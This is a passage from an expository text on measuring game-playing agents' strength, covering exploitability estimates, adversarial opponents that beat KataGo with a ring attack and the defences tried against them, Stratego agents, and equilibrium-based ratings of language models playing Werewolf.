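Local best response relies on a rule of thumb written for poker. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead train a new network to exploit the agent under test, using a tree search like AlphaZero's. They freeze the agent, which makes playing against it an ordinary one-player learning problem. The search samples the agent's hidden cards with the exact probabilities implied by the agent's strategy and its actions so far.

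They first tried this where they could check the answer. Against agents trained by reinforcement learning, the new opponents found 93% of the exact NashConv in Leduc poker and 97% in a small version of Liar's Dice. In Texas hold'em they used three simple players whose exact values are known, again in big blinds per hand:

| Player under test | Exact NashConv | Learned opponent | Local best response |
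|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Local best response does very well against a player who always calls, because its rule of thumb assumes that opponents will call. The learned opponent does much better than local best response against random play, where looking several actions ahead helps.

In small games, this method takes much longer than an exact calculation. In Leduc poker, training took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. But the method can also run on games far too large for an exact calculation, including chess and Go.

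The chess experiment shows that failing to find an exploit is weak evidence that an agent has none. Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero-style program and tested copies saved at different stages of training. The trained opponent learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 steps but none saved after 100,000 or more. Yet the program was far from perfect, since it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent failed because it never won a game by chance and so had no wins to learn from.

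For any trained opponent $b$ and agent $\pi$,

$$u(b,\pi) \;\le\; \max_{b'} u(b',\pi)$$

An agent's true exploitability exceeds the estimate from a trained opponent by the amount that opponent falls short of a best response, which nobody can measure without knowing the true best response. If the opponent finds no weakness, it may only have trained too briefly or started too far from any winning strategy. A failed search is stronger evidence that the agent is hard to exploit if the same method, with the same amount of training, has found known weaknesses in similar agents.

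### An exact comparison of training methods

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) avoids the lower-bound problem by using large games for which exploitability can still be calculated exactly. The games are Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each has between 6 million and 27 million information states, and the paper's software calculates exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

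They wanted to know whether agents for such games need training methods built on game theory. Ordinary self-play can cycle instead of settling on an equilibrium, so researchers had developed many special methods. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that general policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out well, would do at least as well with suitable settings. One of these methods, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next strategy by

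$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{p}\left\{\sum_a p(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\, D(p\,\|\,\rho) \;-\; \frac{D(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})}{\eta}\right\}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$, $q(a)$ is the action's estimated value, and $D$ measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The second term pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference $\rho$, often uniformly random play, which discourages predictable choices. The third term keeps each update small. The other two general methods, PPO and PPG, have terms with similar effects.

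The experiment covered seven methods and five games. For each of the 35 combinations, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three runs each. They then repeated the five best settings with ten new runs each, so that a lucky first result would not decide the ranking. That makes 7,000 runs, each lasting 10 million steps:

| Method | Basis | Exploitability after training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | General policy gradient | Lowest overall, with little between them |
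| R-NaD | Policy gradient with a changing reference strategy | Sometimes close, usually higher |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Sometimes close, usually higher |
| PSRO | Best responses to an equilibrium of saved agents | Mostly high, with occasional success in one Hex game |
| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving poker | High in all five games |

The Hex game in which PSRO sometimes succeeded has a value of 1, meaning the first player can force a win despite the hidden moves. A single unbeatable deterministic strategy is therefore enough for an exploitability of zero, and some PSRO runs found one. In the other games, a good strategy may need to choose actions with the right probabilities in many situations. PSRO must also train a new agent for every strategy it adds, which quickly uses up a limited number of training steps.

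Rudolph and colleagues also played the trained agents against one another. Unlike in the poker competition, the ranking by match results was similar to the ranking by exploitability. They suggest that earlier studies may have undervalued the general methods partly because researchers tuned them by match results, where cycles make it hard to tell whether a new setting is an improvement. These games also need a stronger push towards random play than one-player tasks, so the usual settings may have worked badly.

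Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge most of the ranking's limits. Four of the five games are closely related. They tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and all the methods seemed likely to improve with more than 10 million steps. They also expected the general methods to win, and two of the researchers had helped to invent magnetic mirror descent. They published all their tuning results and code so that supporters of the other methods could look for better settings.

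Theory offers some support. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) prove that one policy-gradient method finds strategies ever closer to a regularised equilibrium, the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs include an extra term like the ones above. The proof covers the best strategy found during training, which may not be the last one.

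In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) later succeeded with plain policy-gradient self-play in an online strategy game with hidden information. Their agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Match results like these show that the method can produce very strong players, but they provide little information about the agent's exploitability.

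### DeepNash and Ataraxos at Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 private hands in Texas hold'em. This makes an exact best response infeasible to compute. It also rules out local best response and the search method of Timbers and colleagues, because both must track exact probabilities for everything the opponent might be hiding. Researchers could still train an opponent that doesn't track these probabilities.

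DeepMind (2022) announced that the play of its Stratego agent, DeepNash, converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. It cited as evidence DeepNash's all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online games platform. DeepNash learned through self-play with R-NaD, a method designed to converge to an equilibrium instead of cycling around it. This suggests low exploitability, but a neural network only approximates the method. In the exact comparison, R-NaD usually ended up more exploitable than the general methods, although those runs were tiny compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion training games.

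DeepNash's ranking on Gravon is even weaker evidence, because the poker programs show that an agent can do well in matches and still lose heavily to an opponent built to exploit it. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, also question how hard the matches were. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games in April 2022, but most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. Its opponents did not know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

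Sokota and colleagues developed a rival agent, Ataraxos, and arranged a harder test for it. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against it over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt to him and had time to prepare between games. He received a fixed fee plus \$100 per win and \$50 per draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

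This is good evidence that Ataraxos is stronger than the best human players. The 20 games were also a much better search for weaknesses than DeepNash's games on Gravon, but they still gave one person few chances to test and refine a plan. In Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces per player, Niemeijer narrowly lost a 50-game series to a version of Ataraxos without search, with 21 wins, 26 losses and 3 draws. He then played 50 more games against the full version, which used the same starting arrangements, and won only 14. What he had learned from the first series did not make up for the stronger opponent.

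Sokota and colleagues also had 22 checkpoints from the training run play each other, with 2,000 games for most pairs. Later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones. Like the comparison of AlphaZero's checkpoints, this one cannot show how the agent would do against a program trained differently.

None of these tests gives a figure for exploitability, even an approximate one. Other researchers may be able to find one for Ataraxos, because its code is public and its training cost less than \$8,000. DeepNash is no longer available for testing. When Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between the two agents, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

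### Low exploitability and ordinary opponents

Even an exact exploitability figure would not show which agent wins most against ordinary opponents. In an example from Timbers and colleagues, a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win, which would distinguish the two programs.

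A player with low exploitability can also miss winnings. In the bluffing game, an equilibrium caller calls half of all bets. Against a bettor who never bluffs, this caller still gives up an average of 1.5 chips, but would give up only 1 by always folding. If the bettor mistakenly checks good hands, however, the bettor's average winnings fall to 1 even if the caller changes nothing. An equilibrium player therefore profits when an opponent takes actions that are never correct, but not when the opponent mixes reasonable actions in the wrong proportions.

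Small games show the same pattern. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues played a near-equilibrium strategy against a reinforcement learning agent. The strategy won 0.72 chips per game, about 30% of what a best response would have won. In Liar's Dice, the share was more than 80%. Rudolph and colleagues argue that in complex games an agent with low exploitability usually wins reliably in practice. This is plausible if most opponents make many outright mistakes, but such an agent does not necessarily win by the largest possible margin.

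An agent that tries to win more by predicting its opponent can do worse when the prediction is wrong. During a game, Ataraxos searches ahead assuming that both sides will play like its own network, while a penalty keeps its choices close to the network's. This search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733 because the search exploited quirks of the network that other opponents do not share.

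## Trained opponents that defeat the strongest Go programs

Even the best Go programs can have serious weaknesses, although they are far stronger than any human and the game hides no information from either player. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is a freely available program that learns by self-play and combines a neural network with a tree search, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo well above human level, even though a novice can beat the opponent.

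### Training against a frozen copy

Timbers and colleagues had already trained opponents to play Go against a copy of AlphaZero. The opponents won 90% of their games when the copy played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits per move. A visit is one step of the search and usually adds one position to the search tree. Wang and colleagues estimated that the copy's strength was between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above that of the best human, so it was still unclear whether a program far above human level would be as vulnerable.

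Their own method works as follows:

1. They freeze KataGo, so that it cannot learn from its losses.
2. They create a new network with random settings. It has about 1 million adjustable numbers, compared with 47 million in KataGo's network.
3. The new network plays KataGo and learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. When the new program searches ahead, it uses its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
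5. It starts against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to stronger versions, and then to the strongest version with more and more search.

Step 4 lets the program find moves that would fail against a good player but work against KataGo. It requires running KataGo's network, but not access to its weights. Step 5 addresses a problem Timbers and colleagues met in chess, where an opponent that never won a game had nothing to learn from.

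### The dispute over the first attack

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid or passing. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins. At the end, each player's area often contains a few enemy stones that could not avoid capture. Human players normally agree that these stones are dead and remove them. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, a program scores the board as it stands, so a player has to capture dead stones before the game ends.

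The first opponent exploited this difference. It secured one corner and left some stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo then passed, the opponent passed too, and KataGo got no points for the area with enemy stones in it. The opponent won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network without search. When KataGo made its last move, the network predicted that KataGo would win by about 135 points on average. Training the opponent took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

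Under human rules, KataGo would have won these games easily. Some people therefore suspected that it had passed because of optional settings that make it end games as humans do. Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned those settings off, and that KataGo had trained under the rules they used, along with many variants. The losses were therefore real, but they revealed a mistake about when to stop playing, and very little search was enough to correct it, since the opponent could no longer win once KataGo used 32 visits per move.

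The researchers then changed KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The first opponent lost every game against this version. The researchers trained a second opponent against the changed version, and this opponent wins by capturing a large group of stones. The result no longer depends on how the players treat dead stones, and the second opponent also beats the original KataGo.

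### A ring of stones

The second opponent begins by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The opponent then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which even a weak human player would see. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack, which refers to the shape of the ring and not to cycles among agents.

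KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a typical game that it loses. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. Wu suggests that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when that information has returned to the start, so it counts the same empty points several times and evaluates the ring as safe.

The attack still works when KataGo searches much further:

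| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Second opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo plays better than the best humans at a few hundred visits, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The opponent's win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 84%, so the opponent very likely still wins more often than it loses. More search does help KataGo in some positions. In eight of ten positions where it had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it preferred a winning move when given 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

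By the original estimate, training this opponent took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Later researchers used a higher figure for KataGo's training and lowered the estimate to 10%. Most of the computing went into running KataGo with a lot of search. The opponent played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

### Other programs and human players

The same opponent won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, although it had trained only against KataGo and still predicted KataGo's moves during these games. Both programs played at a level that the best humans almost never beat. The win rates are low, but they show that the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

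Human players get much better results because they can adapt the plan. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the trained opponent's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a huge advantage. Other players have since used the attack to beat several top programs, including FineArt and Sai.

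Better overall play cannot explain these wins. Wang and colleagues wanted an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to a player KataGo beats, since beating KataGo simply by being better at Go would not count as an exploit.

### The cycle with amateurs

One of the researchers, a Go novice, won both of the published games against the second opponent, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The opponent also played more than 2,300 games on KGS and was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it chose its moves as if people would reply like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the attack works poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

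The trained opponent therefore beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the trained opponent. The researchers do not report how often amateurs in general beat the trained opponent. For the table below, we assume that a player clearly stronger than 17 kyu beats it 90% of the time and always loses to KataGo. Asterisks mark the assumed figures.

| Win rate of row against column | Trained opponent | KataGo, 4,096 visits | Amateur |
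|---|---|---|---|
| Trained opponent | 0.5 | 0.973 | 0.1* |
| KataGo, 4,096 visits | 0.027 | 0.5 | 1* |
| Amateur | 0.9* | 0* | 0.5 |

Without the trained opponent, the equilibrium is KataGo alone. With it, the three-agent rule works out as follows:

- the trained opponent gets 0.5, from KataGo's perfect score against the amateur;
- KataGo gets 0.4, from the amateur's 90% against the trained opponent;
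- the amateur gets 0.473, from the trained opponent's 97.3% against KataGo.

Dividing by the total of 1.373 gives the first row below. The other rows change one figure at a time:

| | Trained opponent | KataGo | Amateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 0.364 | 0.291 | 0.345 |
| Amateur beats trained opponent only 70% of the time | 0.426 | 0.171 | 0.403 |
| KataGo uses 10 million visits | 0.446 | 0.357 | 0.196 |

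The weights depend on the assumptions, but all three players have positive weight as long as each is the favourite against the next in the cycle. KataGo has the smallest weight in the first row, although it is by far the best of the three at ordinary Go. Adding the trained opponent raises KataGo's exploitability within the table from zero to 0.473. Elo ratings fitted to the first table would put all three players within about 40 points of one another, so they would not show KataGo's dominance over amateurs or its weakness against the trained opponent.

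The evidence for this cycle is much better than for AlphaGo's cycle with Zen, because the key result comes from 1,000 games.

A fourth player could end this cycle too. Pelrine beat a version of KataGo in almost every game, and he would presumably beat both the amateur and the trained opponent. If so, the equilibrium would consist of Pelrine alone. A top professional who didn't know the ring attack might beat Pelrine at ordinary Go but lose to KataGo, which would start a new cycle. But a professional who learned the attack could beat all the others.

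### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began training KataGo against the ring attack in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own. They trained new opponents against each defended program, because beating the old opponent would show only that the program had learned to counter that opponent.

Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo with 1,600 visits won all 400 of its games against the original opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the new KataGo, playing with 4,096 visits. The extra training also made the opponent more specialised, as its win rate against the 2022 version of KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

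Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use a ring but leads KataGo to give up two stones in order to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. This opponent won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it did much worse when KataGo searched further. After Wu added examples of the attack to KataGo's training, the opponent won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version.

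**Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 version of KataGo. They trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. When it used at least a little search, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier opponents. The differences between the successive ring attacks look minor to a human, who would defend against all of them in the same way, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, which limited how many variations KataGo could practise against.

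KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this might make large rings of stones hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professionals, but a new opponent still beat it with a ring attack.

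In one test on an 11×11 board, the transformer put White's chance of winning at 80%, although Black was winning. Swapping one stone broke the ring, and the estimate dropped to 2%. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error and that the error is not limited to convolutional networks.

The table shows how the strongest new opponents did against each defence at high levels of search. Training compute is given as a share of the compute used for the program under attack, and includes the training of any earlier opponent that the new one started from.

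| Program under attack | Opponent's training cost | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo, no defence | 10% | 97% | – |
| Chosen positions, May 2023 | 13% | 47% | – |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | – | 78% |

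The 47% and 75% win rates come from different opponents, so the rise does not show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024. Against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, the opponent that attacked the May 2024 version won 35% of games, while the opponent trained for the December 2023 version won 27%. The earlier opponent had probably learned a less effective form of the attack.

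The compute figure in the last row looks high because the transformer had little training of its own and the figure includes the compute used to train the original opponent. The extra training against the transformer took about three quarters as much compute as the transformer's own training.

The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained two further opponents against the KataGo that had been through nine rounds, without using any of the intermediate versions. These opponents won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. More training might have raised the win rates at 4,096 visits, since the original opponent made little progress for a long time before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high levels of search.

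Pelrine could also repeat several of the new attacks by hand. The December 2023 version of KataGo had trained against ring attacks for a year, but he still beat it with two forms of the attack. He needed more than 20 attempts with one form at 512 visits, and only three with the other at 4,096 visits.

### KataGo since 2024

The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They also describe ResTNet, another group's Go network, which combines convolutional and transformer layers. It handles positions from the original ring attack better than a convolutional network of similar size, but still misjudges some of them.

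Later work treats the weakness as an established example. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the KataGo attack with MADRID, a method that searches for situations where trained agents play badly and doesn't require training a new opponent. This could need much less compute than training one, but a bad position is a practical weakness only if an opponent can create it in a real game.

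KataGo's training site announced a new, very strong network in April 2026. Its strength in ordinary games doesn't guarantee that it can withstand a new ring attack, since the versions that lost to earlier ring attacks also played far above human level. A convincing test would train an opponent against this network, using at least as much computing as the earlier attacks did.

Both research groups suggest training programs against a varied population of opponents, as PSRO and AlphaStar's league do, instead of relying on self-play alone. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* also names self-play and something in Go itself as possible causes of the weakness. Two copies of KataGo misjudge rings in the same way, so neither has much reason to attack one. The self-play explanation is plausible but remains untested by the three defences, because they all kept self-play as the main form of training.

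### Perfect play has no cycles

Since both players in Go see everything and the game must end, one can in principle work out perfect play backwards from the final positions. Let $v(s)$ be 1 if Black wins from situation $s$ when both sides play perfectly, and 0 if White wins. Then

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \max_{s'} v(s') & \text{if Black moves next} \\ \min_{s'} v(s') & \text{if White moves next} \end{cases}$$

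where $s'$ ranges over the situations one move later. A situation here includes the earlier positions, because the rules forbid repeating them. In these games White gets 6.5 points for moving second, so there are no ties and one colour can always force a win. A perfect player with that colour can choose a winning move every time and never needs to randomise.

If players take each colour half the time, a perfect player wins at least half its games against any opponent. Its exploitability is zero, and it cannot be part of a cycle because no agent beats it. Cycles in Go therefore exist only because agents make mistakes.

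The trained opponent's win rate also sets a minimum on how often KataGo throws away a winning position. KataGo has the theoretically winning colour in half the games, so losses with the other colour can account for at most half of all games. If the opponent's win rate is $q$, KataGo must therefore throw away a winning position in at least a share $q - \tfrac{1}{2}$ of the games, which is 47% at 4,096 visits.

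None of this helps anyone build the perfect player. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and even the 9×9 game is not completely understood. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new version of KataGo's collection of analysed openings. Most of the lines thought to lead to a draw stayed the same, but the evaluations of some other variations changed substantially.

### Do cycles fade near the top?

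Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top hypothesis is that cycles become rare at the highest levels of skill. Wang and colleagues take this to imply that comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, and they present their cycle as evidence against this.

The defended versions provide another cycle, with two superhuman members. The 2022 KataGo beats the version with nine rounds of defence in 66% of games, because the defence slightly weakened that version's ordinary play. The defended version beats the original trained opponent, which beats the 2022 KataGo in 97% of games. If the defended version also beats the original trained opponent in about 97% of games, the equilibrium weights of the 2022 KataGo, the defended version and the original trained opponent are roughly 3:3:1.

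Tseng and colleagues also tracked the vision transformer and a small convolutional network during training, and both became more vulnerable to the original opponent as they got stronger. However, that opponent had trained mainly against strong programs. An early version of KataGo often escaped a related attack because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group under attack. Such a program may be easier to beat in other ways, so its resistance to this opponent does not mean it has fewer weaknesses.

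The other reading is that the hypothesis concerns strategies near perfect play, and KataGo is not near it. A program can be far better than humans and still far from perfect, as KataGo evidently is, since it loses almost half its games against a novice-level opponent. The trained opponent and the amateur are also weak players by any ordinary standard, so their cycle with KataGo connects very different levels of skill, whereas the hypothesis is about the number of cycles among agents at the same level.

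Results on small boards seem to support this reading. Wu regards 8×8 Go as tentatively solved by KataGo, and neither group's opponents won with a ring attack on any board smaller than 11×11. That could also be because a small board leaves less room for a ring, or because the opponents played few of their training games on the smallest boards.

The second reading describes the hypothesis more accurately, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test on a full-sized board, because any cycle found among strong programs can be dismissed by saying the programs were not strong enough. The attacks do refute the more practical belief that a program far above human level must be too close to the top to have a reliable exploit that can be found with little compute. A table of results between KataGo's own versions would not have revealed this exploit, because none of those versions had learned to attack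 a ring.

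## Games with more than two players: Werewolf in Game Arena

In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go or heads-up poker, an equilibrium strategy wins at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee no longer holds when a game has three or more players, or when two players' interests partly coincide. Researchers evaluate agents in such games with other kinds of equilibrium, or use voting rules instead. Game Arena applies both methods to the same results from Werewolf, an eight-player game of hidden identities.

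### What goes wrong with Nash equilibria

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment. Each can go or wait. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff and the second is the column driver's:

| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −4, −4 | 1, 0 |
| Wait | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other waits. In the third, each driver goes with probability 0.2, so going has an expected payoff of $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0$, the same as waiting. Like the two friends choosing between the opera and the cinema, the drivers prefer different equilibria, since each prefers the one in which they go and the other waits. If both go, they crash.

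In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and the players lose nothing by picking strategies from different ones. In other games they can lose by doing so, and a Nash equilibrium is also much harder to compute.

### Correlated equilibrium

A traffic light solves the drivers' problem by giving one driver green and the other red, with each driver getting green half the time. The driver with green knows that the other has red, so going gains 1, while the driver with red knows that the other is going, so going would lose 4. Neither driver gains by disobeying, nobody crashes, and each averages 0.5.

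The light is an example of a correlated equilibrium. A device draws a combination of strategies from a known distribution $\sigma$ and privately recommends to each player their part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by switching from any recommended strategy $a$ to another strategy $a'$:

$$\sum_{a_{-p}} \sigma(a, a_{-p})\left[u_p(a', a_{-p}) - u_p(a, a_{-p})\right] \le 0$$

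Here $u_p$ is the payoff of player $p$ and $a_{-p}$ stands for the other players' strategies. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must decide whether to follow the recommendation or play a fixed strategy before hearing the recommendation. The equilibrium only requires that no fixed strategy gives a player a higher average payoff than following the recommendation.

The two definitions coincide when each player has two actions, as at the crossing, but they differ in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a device picks a move at random and recommends it to both players. A player gains nothing by committing to a fixed move before hearing the recommendation, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears "rock" would switch to paper, knowing that the opponent has also been told to play rock, so it is not a correlated equilibrium.

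Both definitions consist of linear inequalities, so these equilibria can be found by linear programming. There are usually many, since every Nash equilibrium also qualifies, so researchers need a rule for choosing one (the problem of equilibrium selection). A common rule is to choose the distribution with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the inequalities allow.

Marris, Lanctot and colleagues turned these equilibria into ratings in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022). A strategy's rating is its average payoff when the device recommends it. At the crossing, going scores 1 and waiting scores 0. A plain average over the other driver's two actions would reverse the order, giving −1.5 for going and 0 for waiting, because it assumes that the other driver ignores the light half the time.

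These ratings match Nash averaging in two-player zero-sum games when both methods use the same rule for choosing an equilibrium. Marris and colleagues also applied the ratings to eight types of agent, several of them deep reinforcement learners, as the agents learned a three-player version of the bidding game Goofspiel. Agents that formed a cycle received similar ratings, while plain averages ranked them one above another.

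### Werewolf and its players

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the platform's chess, poker and Werewolf competitions. The competitors are general-purpose language models that receive the game as text and get no extra training for it, unlike the agents in the earlier cases, which learned the particular game they played.

In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and know each other's role. The others are four villagers, a doctor and a seer, all on the village's side. Each night the doctor protects one player, the seer learns one player's role, and the werewolves choose a victim. Each day the survivors debate and vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the surviving players.

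Under the usual rules, the village had an easy plan in which the seer revealed their role at once and the doctor protected the seer every night. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview playing all eight seats, the village won 73.4% of 500 games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then barred the doctor from protecting themselves or the same player two nights in a row, ended random eliminations after tied votes, and rotated who speaks and votes first. The village's win rate fell to 56.7%. Other models might use different plans, so the new rules may be less balanced for them.

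A full empirical game would need a result for every line-up. Eight models can fill the seats in 760,320 ways, even if players with the same role are treated as interchangeable, but the competition had only 31,472 games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore reduce the results to 32 numbers, the win rate $v(a, r)$ of each model $a$ in each of four roles $r$.

### Two players choose models and a third chooses the role

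They build a three-player game from these win rates. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a role. If the model players choose $a$ and $b$ and the role player chooses $r$, the payoffs are

$$u_1 = v(a,r) - v(b,r), \qquad u_2 = -u_1, \qquad u_{\text{role}} = |u_1|$$

Each model player wants the model with the higher win rate in the chosen role. The role player wants a role in which the two models' win rates differ, whichever model is ahead. This differs from the version of Nash averaging in which an opponent looks for tasks that agents do badly on, because a role in which every model fails gives the role player no payoff.

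A small example shows how this can change a ranking. Suppose there are two models and two roles:

| Win rate | As villager | As seer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 50% |
| Y | 58% | 56% |

Since a game has four villagers and one seer, X has the higher average win rate over these seats, at 58.0% against 57.6% for Y. The three-player game, however, has a Nash equilibrium that favours X, in which both model players choose X and the role player chooses villager, and another that favours Y, in which both model players choose Y and the role player chooses seer. The role player cannot gain by switching in either case, because every role earns it zero when both model players choose the same model.

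The maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium combines them. By hand calculation, its probabilities are:

| | Villager | Seer |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Both choose Y | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| One chooses each | 0 | 0.17 |

A model's rating is its average payoff when the other model and the role are drawn from this distribution. Y breaks even and X scores −1.4 percentage points, so their order reverses. The seer role has 42% of the weight in this distribution but only 20% of the seats in the game, because it separates the models more than other roles do.

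*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) developed the framework that Game Arena uses. In that paper's version, one of the two model players receives a penalty for choosing the same model as the other, which discourages equilibria where the third player is indifferent. Game Arena's published payoffs don't include this penalty. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reject a Nash equilibrium because it might put all its weight on one role, which would make the ratings depend on noise in that role's results. They use maximum entropy to include as many models and roles as possible.

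They also adjust the payoffs for the variance of match results. They treat each win rate as a normal distribution around its measured value and use the probability that one model's rate is higher than the other's. This is meant to give noisy comparisons less weight, but the published formula shrinks well-measured differences as much as noisy ones, because it uses the standard deviation of a single game, $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, which does not fall as the number of games grows. By that formula, a model that wins 60% of the time has a 56% chance of being better than one that wins 50%, however many games they have played. With the standard error from 1,000 games each, the chance would be almost 100%.

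The confidence intervals come from drawing 1,000 new sets of games at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and solving the game again for each set.

### The Werewolf ranking

The models were those available in February 2026. The Elo ratings come from a separate analysis, in which one model beats another by getting a better result in the same game:

| Model | Equilibrium rating (95% interval) | Elo rating (95% interval) |
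|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
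| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 |

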